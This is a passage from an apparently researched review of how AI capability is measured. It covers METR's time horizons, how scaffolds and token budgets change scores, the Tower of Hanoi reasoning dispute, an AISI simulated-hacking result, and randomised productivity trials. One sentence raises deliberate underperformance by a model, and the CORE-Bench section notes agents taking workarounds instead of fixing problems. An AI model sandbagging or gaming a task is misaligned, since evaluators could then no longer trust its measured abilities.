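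METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging only their successful attempts. For HCAST, it kept 286 of about 460 attempts, after dropping failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Someone who gives up after six hours would probably have needed longer to finish. Leaving that person out makes the task look shorter than it is, so an agent that completes it gets too little credit. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Most critics of METR's chart have the opposite concern, that it makes AI look too strong.

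Even an exact human time may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. In METR's original data, human time explained 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. *How to game the METR plot* suggested that this was due to the tasks lasting a few seconds, and when a commenter removed them, the figure fell to 51%. One of METR's researchers replied that the figure must fall when the remaining tasks are more alike in length. If every task took people 47 minutes, human time could not explain any of the variation. The reply is convincing because success fell with task length at nearly the same rate after the short tasks were removed.

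Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be much less useful for predicting whether AI will succeed at it. Fithian notes that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, knowing a model's time horizon would help little in predicting which tasks it can do.

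The horizons for 80% success are less reliable than those for 50%. METR fits a curve with two parameters, so the curve's two ends cannot move separately. METR (2026) notes that a model that gets better at long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the whole curve and lower it at the short end. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. An agent may complete a typical two-hour task almost every time and still fail every time at an unusually hard task of the same length. If the critique is right, an 80% horizon of six hours should be about 36 minutes. The correction shortens all models' 80% horizons but does not change how fast they grow.

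### Why the trend can be sturdier than the level

Suppose that the people METR timed were slow, and a typical professional would need only half as long for every task. Every horizon is then twice as long as it should be, but each model's horizon is still the same multiple of the previous model's. In the formula for h(t), an error by a factor c that affects all models alike changes h₀ to c × h₀ and leaves T as it was. The line on the chart moves up or down and keeps its slope. The effect is the same as moving all the dates by

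T × log₂(c)

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 equals about 4.3 months of progress. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizon by 28 to 47%, which equals 1.3 to 2 months of progress. Two people can therefore disagree by a factor of two about today's horizon but by less than four months about when AI passed a given level.

Many errors affect all models alike, because all models face the same tasks. If METR picked tasks that are easy for AI, it lengthened every model's horizon. METR gave this as its reason for trusting the slope more than any single model's horizon. The choice of curve also has little effect on the trend. One of METR's researchers replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight line and still got exponential growth, and a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* who assumed no overall shape got a similar trend with somewhat wider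 intervals.

An error that varies with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend line. METR found such an error when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI later dropped. It relied on annotators' estimates of how long the tasks take, which were much too short for the easiest tasks. Weak models, which solve mainly easy tasks, therefore got horizons that were too short, making later models seem to have improved more than they had. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

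ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar error in METR's own data and asked METR for the figures needed to test for it. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for everyone else. If this had no effect on one-hour tasks but made 54-hour tasks look like 27-hour ones, a measured rise from 1 hour to 27 (about 4.75 doublings) would really be a rise from 1 hour to 54 (about 5.75). A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then really be about three months, and AI would have improved faster than METR reported.

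A reliable trend up to now also doesn't establish how progress will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the same data about equally well, but the curves diverge strongly after the last data point.

### Does any scale have equal units?

Lewis objects that no scale of AI capability has equal units, and this objection would apply even if METR's hours were exact. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* made a similar point with the scores below, which are rough averages over METR's tasks for three models from 2025.

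| Model | Average score | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 4 hours 49 minutes |

The same test results can be used to argue that AI progress is stalling, because a year of huge investment raised scores by nine percentage points, or that AI made a big leap, because the length of task it can do tripled. One of METR's researchers explained the connection in the comments. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length, and models' scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. Each extra point therefore multiplies the time horizon by about the same factor, which is around 1.14 for these three models.

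Lewis shows that if hours were units of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before it, which is hard to believe. Other scales have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rises in nearly a straight line where METR's horizons curve sharply upwards. But the size of the index's steps depends on an assumption about how ability turns into scores, and other assumptions fit the scores just as well.

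Time horizons can be useful even if no scale measures capability in equal units. A manager deciding how large a job to give an agent can use a 27-hour horizon directly, provided that METR's tasks resemble the manager's. If the agent can soon do jobs twice as long, the manager benefits, whether or not the agent has become twice as capable.

Claims that progress is speeding up are more vulnerable, though some are safer than others. Stretching one part of a scale and squeezing another can turn a steady rise into a gradually accelerating one, so gradual acceleration on a chart proves little. A sudden change of pace is harder to explain away. If capability C is a smooth, increasing function g of the measured score s, then

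dC/dt = g′(s) × ds/dt

The slope g′(s) is the same just before and just after the pace changes, so if the score suddenly starts to rise twice as fast, capability does too. To deny this, a critic has to show that the scale has a bend at that point.

The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time is such a bend. A small gain in ability can move a model's true horizon across most of that range. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had horizons in that range just before the faster progress that METR saw in 2024. But METR's simpler curve smooths over the bend. Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI system, using human time only as a first guess at a task's difficulty. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's published horizons, so the bend probably does not explain the speed-up on METR's chart.

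Lewis suspects another cause, which is harder to test. People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, and they keep changing the benchmarks as models improve. METR's horizons and Epoch's index both show faster progress from 2024, but both depend on tasks people chose this way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

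## Experiments that change the effort put into one model

METR picks a scaffold and a budget for each model it tests, and another careful team may pick differently. Even when the model stays the same, testers can vary the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the inference budget and the number of tries, and they can train the model further. Call one combination of these choices a set-up, e, and write s(e) for the share of tasks that the model completes with it. The model's capability under a given set of rules is then

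max s(e), over all set-ups e that the rules allow

Nobody can try every set-up, so the best score found so far is a lower bound on a model's capability, as long as the answers have not leaked and the grading is sound. If one team finds 46% and another finds 55%, both can be right about their own set-up, and the model's capability is at least 55%. A model may also underperform deliberately, which would make a low score even weaker evidence of what it cannot do.

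To find out whether the model or the set-up caused a failure, someone has to keep the model and change the set-up.

### One model in several scaffolds

The 46% and 55% are real scores, rounded. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Papers often present gains of two to four points as a meaningful advance in models, so changing the scaffold raised the score here by more than many new models do.

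*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that on a public SWE-bench leaderboard with 500 tasks, the best and worst scaffolds for the same model differ by a median of 15.6 points. Teams submitted their entries on different dates, so this is not a clean experiment. Even repeat entries with the same model and scaffold differ by a median of 5.4 points. One company's agent solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks in three entries that all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presumably because the company kept improving the scaffold.

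*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a more controlled test of three models with four scaffolds on the same 15 tasks from τ-bench. In these tasks, an agent handles requests from a simulated shop customer. GPT-4o's score moved by up to 27 points, or four tasks, when only the scaffold changed. A scaffold that puts worked examples in the prompt widened the gap between two Claude models from one task to three. But chance alone could move a score by about two tasks, so the test is too small to show which scaffold suits which model.

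A scaffold, the software through which a model works as an agent, can change a score a lot even though it contains no intelligence of its own. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published results by running the researchers' code. GPT-5.4 read an answer off a picture of a chart in 1% of runs with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI, and in 56% of runs with another scaffold, CORE-Agent. Accuracy was also lower with CORE-Agent, largely because models using it more often used workarounds instead of fixing a problem directly.

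Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank against each other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings are under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Similarity was 0.85 on a hard version of CORE-Bench but only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, although the second figure is uncertain and could be as high as 0.58. Two teams testing the same models on web browsing with different scaffolds could therefore rank different models first without either making a mistake.

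### Larger budgets and more tries

The most systematic study of inference budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three Anthropic and three OpenAI models, dating from May 2025 to March 2026, on five benchmarks. AISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and avoided tuning it to any benchmark, to find out what anyone could get from a model using general methods.

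The researchers made three changes to the usual way of testing. They raised the budget to between 5 million and 30 million tokens per run. They also used context compaction, in which the model replaced the earlier part of a run with a summary once the run passed 130,000 tokens, so that it could continue beyond the amount of text it can take in at once. And they let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, they told the model after each answer whether it was right, and in the other half they told it only that the answer had been saved. A second model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

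The table gives the average gain from raising the budget, in percentage points (for HealthBench, in points on its own scale). The last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, since some budgets grew far more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
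| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores at the usual token budgets fall well below those at larger budgets on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but only slightly below on the two software benchmarks. They are right about the usual budgets, but TerminalBench scores rose little mainly because the budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget made almost no difference, so a low score there is less likely to be due to a lack of tokens.

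Scores on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, barely improved with a budget 625 times as large. The models may have lacked medical knowledge that longer thinking could not supply, and they had no tools to look it up. The paper also suggests that the grading model may have been unable to recognise better answers, or that the scaffold may not have suited the benchmark. Testing the models with a search tool would help distinguish these explanations.

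More tries raised the success rate on every benchmark. The gain from the first answer to the best one was 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The HealthBench figure seems inconsistent with the table because it uses a different scoring method. An answer counted as a success if it scored above 0.38, so a small improvement near that threshold could turn a failure into a success. Most of the gain also came within the first three answers, which may have fitted into the usual budget.

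Counting only a model's best answer is generous, however. On Humanity's Last Exam, further tries added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 when it did not. Even the 9-point gain depends on someone being able to pick the right answer from the list afterwards. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, most scores fell, and HealthBench scores fell the most because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The larger figures therefore apply only where answers are easy to check, and elsewhere the smaller ones are closer to what a user would get.

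Attempts can also run in parallel. The researchers compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. The three newest of the six models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did worse on FrontierMath with the budget split, apparently because they needed the depth of one long run.

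Newer models also gained more from large budgets, since they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A benchmark with a small fixed budget may therefore understate progress more with each generation. Larger budgets also helped in AISI's tests of hacking ability, where all ten models in one set of challenges were still improving near the limit of 50 million tokens. In April 2026, AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on a simulated attack with 32 steps and plotted the steps completed against the tokens used, so readers can look up the result for the budget that matters to them. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

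The study's limits mostly make its measured gains too low. It used one scaffold, and a scaffold of the same general style came last with all three models in the small τ-bench test. It did not measure compaction separately, and it included only 12 FrontierMath problems, some of which newer models may have seen in training.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking*, set off an argument in which critics attacked almost every part of its set-up. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes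 at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

The models had to write out every move without tools, within 64,000 tokens. The researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, which for the Tower of Hanoi was around eight disks. Near that point the models wrote less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises.

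Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the failures on the experiment's design. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, which exceeds the models' output limit. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple had counted every attempt as a failure. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

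Apple's revised paper drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The main result still holds, because an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the token limit, but argued that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

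*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on six models with up to 12 disks. It used other models to read the working and separate attempts that stopped because the model wrongly believed it was running out of tokens from attempts with real errors. Early stopping accounted for 73% of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% of those of DeepSeek-R1, the two models at the centre of Apple's paper, but 11% of those of the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. So Lawsen was right about many failures of the older models. The shares are rough, because a model might mention running out of tokens when it is also stuck.

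Apple had replied that the models it tested made their first wrong move early, for example around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. This is evidence of real errors, but Apple analysed only answers in the requested format, which may have excluded many attempts that stopped without a full list of moves. The two teams may have been describing different failures of the same models.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the problem of output length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together struggled from four disks, often moving back and forth without end, so a more elaborate scaffold does not always help. In River Crossing, however, Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had little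 trouble with a boat for two. Apple's revised paper cites its three-pair puzzle, which used a boat for two, as evidence that models collapse early even on solvable cases. Gemini's results show that only some reasoning models fail this way.

### Does a sudden collapse mean a failure to reason?

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves a puzzle of L moves with probability p^L. With p = 0.997, it solves the five-disk puzzle 91% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 46% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle 5% of the time. Rare errors can therefore make accuracy collapse suddenly as disks are added. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first part of a ten-disk solution, varied the length of that part, and found that accuracy fell as it would if small random errors were adding up.

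However, random errors at a fixed rate do not explain all of Apple's results. A model that typically makes its first error around move 40 should fail the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Errors seem to become more common as the puzzle grows, a pattern that could not have shown up in the experiment that used only ten disks.

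Later models' accuracy still collapses when they work without tools. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a certain puzzle size. They take the sudden drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But their paper contains the p^L formula, which predicts an equally sudden drop for a solver that follows the right method and rarely slips. The models tested are also older than GPT-6 Astra, so the study cannot show where the newest models fail.

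Further training can change the point at which a model fails. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model from OpenAI on correct Tower of Hanoi solutions that showed no sign of stopping early. Its success rate at finding the shortest path through a small grid, a task not included in this training, rose from 3% to 30%. Training on all correct solutions, including those that expressed concern about length, raised it to 23%, so most of the gain came from practice on correct solutions of any kind. It is hard to tell whether such training brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one, but the model probably already had most of what it needed for the grids, since practice on a different puzzle was enough to raise its success rate.

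Apple compares the ban on writing code to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher knows that software can do it but wants to see whether the student understands. The comparison is partly fair, because the Tower of Hanoi program is in many textbooks and a model could reproduce it from memory. But someone who wants the puzzle solved has no reason to forbid the program. The models Apple tested could not reliably write out hundreds of moves unaided, while several models of the time could write a program that does it. Both findings are about capability, under different rules, and people who accept both can still disagree about which ability to call "reasoning".

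### A hacking test and its conditions

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time, so the true rate under these conditions is probably higher. The median run took 15.4 hours, much longer than the five in Constantin's headline, and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

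Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would make the models refuse such requests from the public. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding. A mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services.

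Other conditions may have lowered the result. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved it. These changes would have made little difference to the success rate, which was already at its maximum, but could have reduced the time and cost.

A security manager cannot learn from this test whether an AI can break into the company's network now, because the company may have staff who would notice. The test is much more informative for someone deciding whether to release the model's weights, which would let anyone remove the safeguards. Comparing the two Astra models with GPT-5.6 Sol is also more reliable than looking at the success rate alone, since all three faced the same network.

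*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in a test on real software and hardware the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". Yet the same model passed AISI's hardest test every time. Both results can be true because the targets and conditions differed, but two people who had each read only one of them would have very different views of the model.

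### Can testers try too hard?

Some critics have the opposite worry, that heavy elicitation measures the skill of the engineers who built the set-up, or a system that nobody uses. Part of this worry is statistical. Suppose that four scaffolds each have a true success rate of 70%. On a test of 15 tasks, the best of their four scores will average about 82% through luck alone. A team that tries many scaffolds and publishes the best score will therefore overstate what its scaffold can do, and the score is no longer a safe lower bound. METR avoids this by choosing its scaffold on separate practice tasks.

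The engineers can also put part of the answer into the set-up. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that one of τ-bench's official scaffolds gives the model examples that overlap with the test. Someone who saw only the higher score would attribute it to good elicitation.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues, however, that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one on a hard benchmark, and finds that new scaffolds mostly preserve the ranking of the agents. This suggests that results depend more on the model than on the scaffold. The exception is a scaffold that a company has built around its own models, which may give them an advantage they would lose with other scaffolds.

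*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends that testers studying a model run it in several scaffolds and report how much the conclusions change. For a product, it recommends testing the model in the scaffold that customers will get and treating that scaffold as part of the system. Ordinary users mostly have weaker set-ups than the ones in this section, so a low estimate from them and a high one from a testing institute can both be accurate.

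Whether anyone would use a heavy set-up depends on its price and the help it needs. AISI's set-up costs $168 a run, which many attackers could afford. But much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from telling the model after each answer whether it was right, and a doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis cannot do that.

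## Randomised trials of people working with AI

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the change in a person's speed or success from having AI help. A model's test score does not show how much uplift it would give a doctor or a programmer. The most trustworthy way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who gets AI, or which tasks a person may do with it, and compare the average results.

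Trials assign AI use at random because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. In *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, a German review of the evidence on AI coding, the software team leader Thomas (2026) points out that curious people, fast workers and people with easy tasks pick up a new tool first. If researchers simply compared them with everyone else, they would attribute these advantages to the tool. Random assignment spreads such people and tasks evenly across the groups with and without AI, apart from chance differences whose likely size statisticians can calculate. The result also doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how well the work went. But it is only an average for the particular people, tasks and tools in the trial.

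### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in the first half of 2025, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already knew. On average the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

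The developers first listed bug fixes, new features and other tasks that they already wanted to do, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Some other trials count finished pieces of work, which can mislead because developers with AI may just split their work into smaller pieces. Listing the tasks before the coin flip prevents this problem. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and developers could use AI for 136 of them but not for the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

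The researchers estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log T = α + βA + δ log F

Here T is the time the task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Allowing AI multiplies the expected time by e^β. Including F makes the estimate of the AI effect more precise, because the forecast predicts much of how long a task takes. It also corrects for a chance imbalance, since the tasks assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, with an average F of 116 minutes against 106. The raw average times differed by 34%, and adjusting for the forecasts reduced the difference to 19%.

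Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%.

The slowdown survived most of the obvious checks. It was about the same when the researchers timed the work from screen recordings instead of developers' own reports, and when they left out developers who didn't finish some tasks. The small number of developers is a bigger weakness. Another 16 might have produced a different result, and the interval doesn't fully account for that because it treats the 246 tasks as independent.

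### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and old, and working on them required knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line of code must stay because old data depends on it. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The developers also overestimated the AI, so they probably kept using it where they would have been faster alone.

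Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation of the slowdown. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor did work faster with AI. This could mean that the tool takes a long time to master, or it could be chance.

The maintainer of jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, did nine tasks with AI and ten without in the trial, and described the experience on domenic.me. The agent did not follow the style of neighbouring files when it wrote tests, got stuck on simple formatting errors, and needed constant checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that was not in the web standard. One batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the forecast hour. The maintainer wrote that getting the agent to do repetitive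 work was more fun than doing it by hand, but probably not faster.

This is one person's account, but it suggests how people can feel faster while working more slowly. Several other participants found work with AI less tiring, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have been making a reasonable trade, giving up some speed for easier work.

The jsdom maintainer expected larger gains from running many agents at once and reviewing their work in turn. The user would then lose little time if one agent wasted half an hour searching for a file. METR's trial did not test this, because the maintainer worked on one task at a time.

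### The follow-up and its missing tasks

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported data from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so taken at face value the data are consistent with either a substantial speed-up or a small slowdown.

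METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The table shows how the main problems probably affected the result.

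| Problem | Effect on the data | Measured speed-up is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Developers refused to join | People who expected the most from AI are missing | too small |
| Developers held back tasks | Tasks on which they expected AI to help most are missing | too small |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | Reluctant developers had less reason to join or to submit such tasks | too small |
| Some developers left no-AI tasks unfinished | The slowest no-AI tasks may be missing | too small |
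| Developers ran several agents at once | Nobody knows exactly how long each task took | too small or too large |

When a developer runs several agents at once, the error in the measured time depends on how the developer counts it. Including time spent on other work while an agent runs makes AI look slower than it is. A developer who instead excludes all the time an agent is working may leave out the time lost by switching between jobs.

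Leaving out even a few tasks can greatly change a trial's result. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, a saving of 90%. Suppose such tasks would fill a tenth of a developer's time without AI, and AI saves 4% on everything else. The true saving is then about 13% (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 90%), but a trial without those tasks would measure 4%.

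A sceptic can reply that developers held tasks back because of what they expected from AI, and that such expectations were badly wrong in the first trial, so AI might have slowed them down on some of the missing tasks too. But people who misjudge the average gain may still know which tasks gain most, and it is hard to be mistaken about a difference as large as two hours versus 20. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) went further, saying that the new data suggested "material acceleration" from more recent models.

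METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers cannot choose, and trials in which each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design stops people from holding back individual tasks, but it would probably deter even more of those who rely on AI from taking part.

### Felt speed since then

If trials are losing the heaviest users of AI, one alternative is to ask those users how much faster they have become. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. This would mean two thirds less time per task, far more than either group saved in the follow-up.

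Part of the difference may come from whether the question is about speed or value. A researcher with AI can build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but might never have built it without AI. When METR asked people how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Even these may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR leans towards thinking that their answers were more realistic. AI companies' surveys of their own employees also rely on self-reported gains, which may be too high for the same reason.

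Thomas describes a similar gap in a three-week trial of 106 developers at a large software company. The researchers measured no change in developers' output or working time, though 84% reported that AI had improved their daily work. The trial was short, so the researchers could have missed a real effect. These results make a report of a threefold gain weak evidence of one, though they don't show that people still overestimate their speed by 40 percentage points, as they did in early 2025.

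### Other people and other tasks

Earlier coding trials had found large gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites one in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with AI, and experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies in which AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. The company experiments used a version of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023 that mostly completed code as people typed. This older AI produced a gain and newer AI later produced a slowdown, so the age of the tools cannot explain the difference. The work was also different, because the JavaScript task was to write a basic web server from scratch, which needs no knowledge of an existing project. In the company experiments, less experienced developers gained most.

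*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. In this trial, 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Half could use a coding agent, and the rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model about as old as the tools in METR's first trial. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, and a trial that stopped there would have shown only this gain. But they understood their code less well, and they had little advantage left when everyone had to extend the game without the agent.

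A trial at Figma, which makes design software, found a similar difference between users in another profession. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) had 50 designers and 50 product managers change the design of a social media app, half of them with Figma's own AI tool. Among participants who completed the tasks, those with AI took about 20% less time. Most of the gain went to the product managers, who design less often, while the designers saved time only on the hardest of the three tasks. Figma had an interest in the result, and leaving out people who did not finish partly undoes the random assignment, because AI may change who finishes.

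Results also depend on the tools the AI can use. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short work tasks, and let some of them use one of 13 models in a plain chat window. An acceptable piece of work earned $15, or $30 if experts graded it highly, and Merali divided these earnings by the time taken. AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing. On tasks that required other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34 a minute and could have been due to chance. A chat window cannot operate a spreadsheet, so an agent that can might do much better on those tasks.

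Trials also reach different results because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants, though a typical study used five. The choice of measure can affect whether AI appears to help. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, found that clinicians with AI wrote better notes and more often chose an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients of clinicians without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Because failures were so rare, the trial's 9,691 patients were too few to detect a modest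 benefit.

### Uplift and what a system can do alone

A very capable system can still add little to a person's work. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which were already old when the study appeared. The others used whatever they would use at home, mostly web searches.

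Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of cases, often because people had left out symptoms. People with a model named a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so even when one had come up, they kept it at most about half the time. People without a model did better, so the models' 95% score when tested alone and their negative effect on people's answers were both accurate results.

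Users who know more about a subject can get much more from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 participants in which students picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without one. Medical students probably know better than the public which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to take seriously.

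Uplift in quality can also stay flat while models improve. In Merali's experiment, models trained with more compute produced better work on their own, but people using them did no better work than people using models trained with less. Merali suggests that people stop once the work meets their own standard. Each year of model progress did, however, cut the time they took per task by about 8%.

The same distinction applies to METR's 2025 trial. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of the required code on their own, but without tests or documentation. Such code may be very useful to someone who needs only a rough working version, even if a developer who must check every line gains nothing from it. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that the AI of the time could not program.

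### How both sides used the 19%

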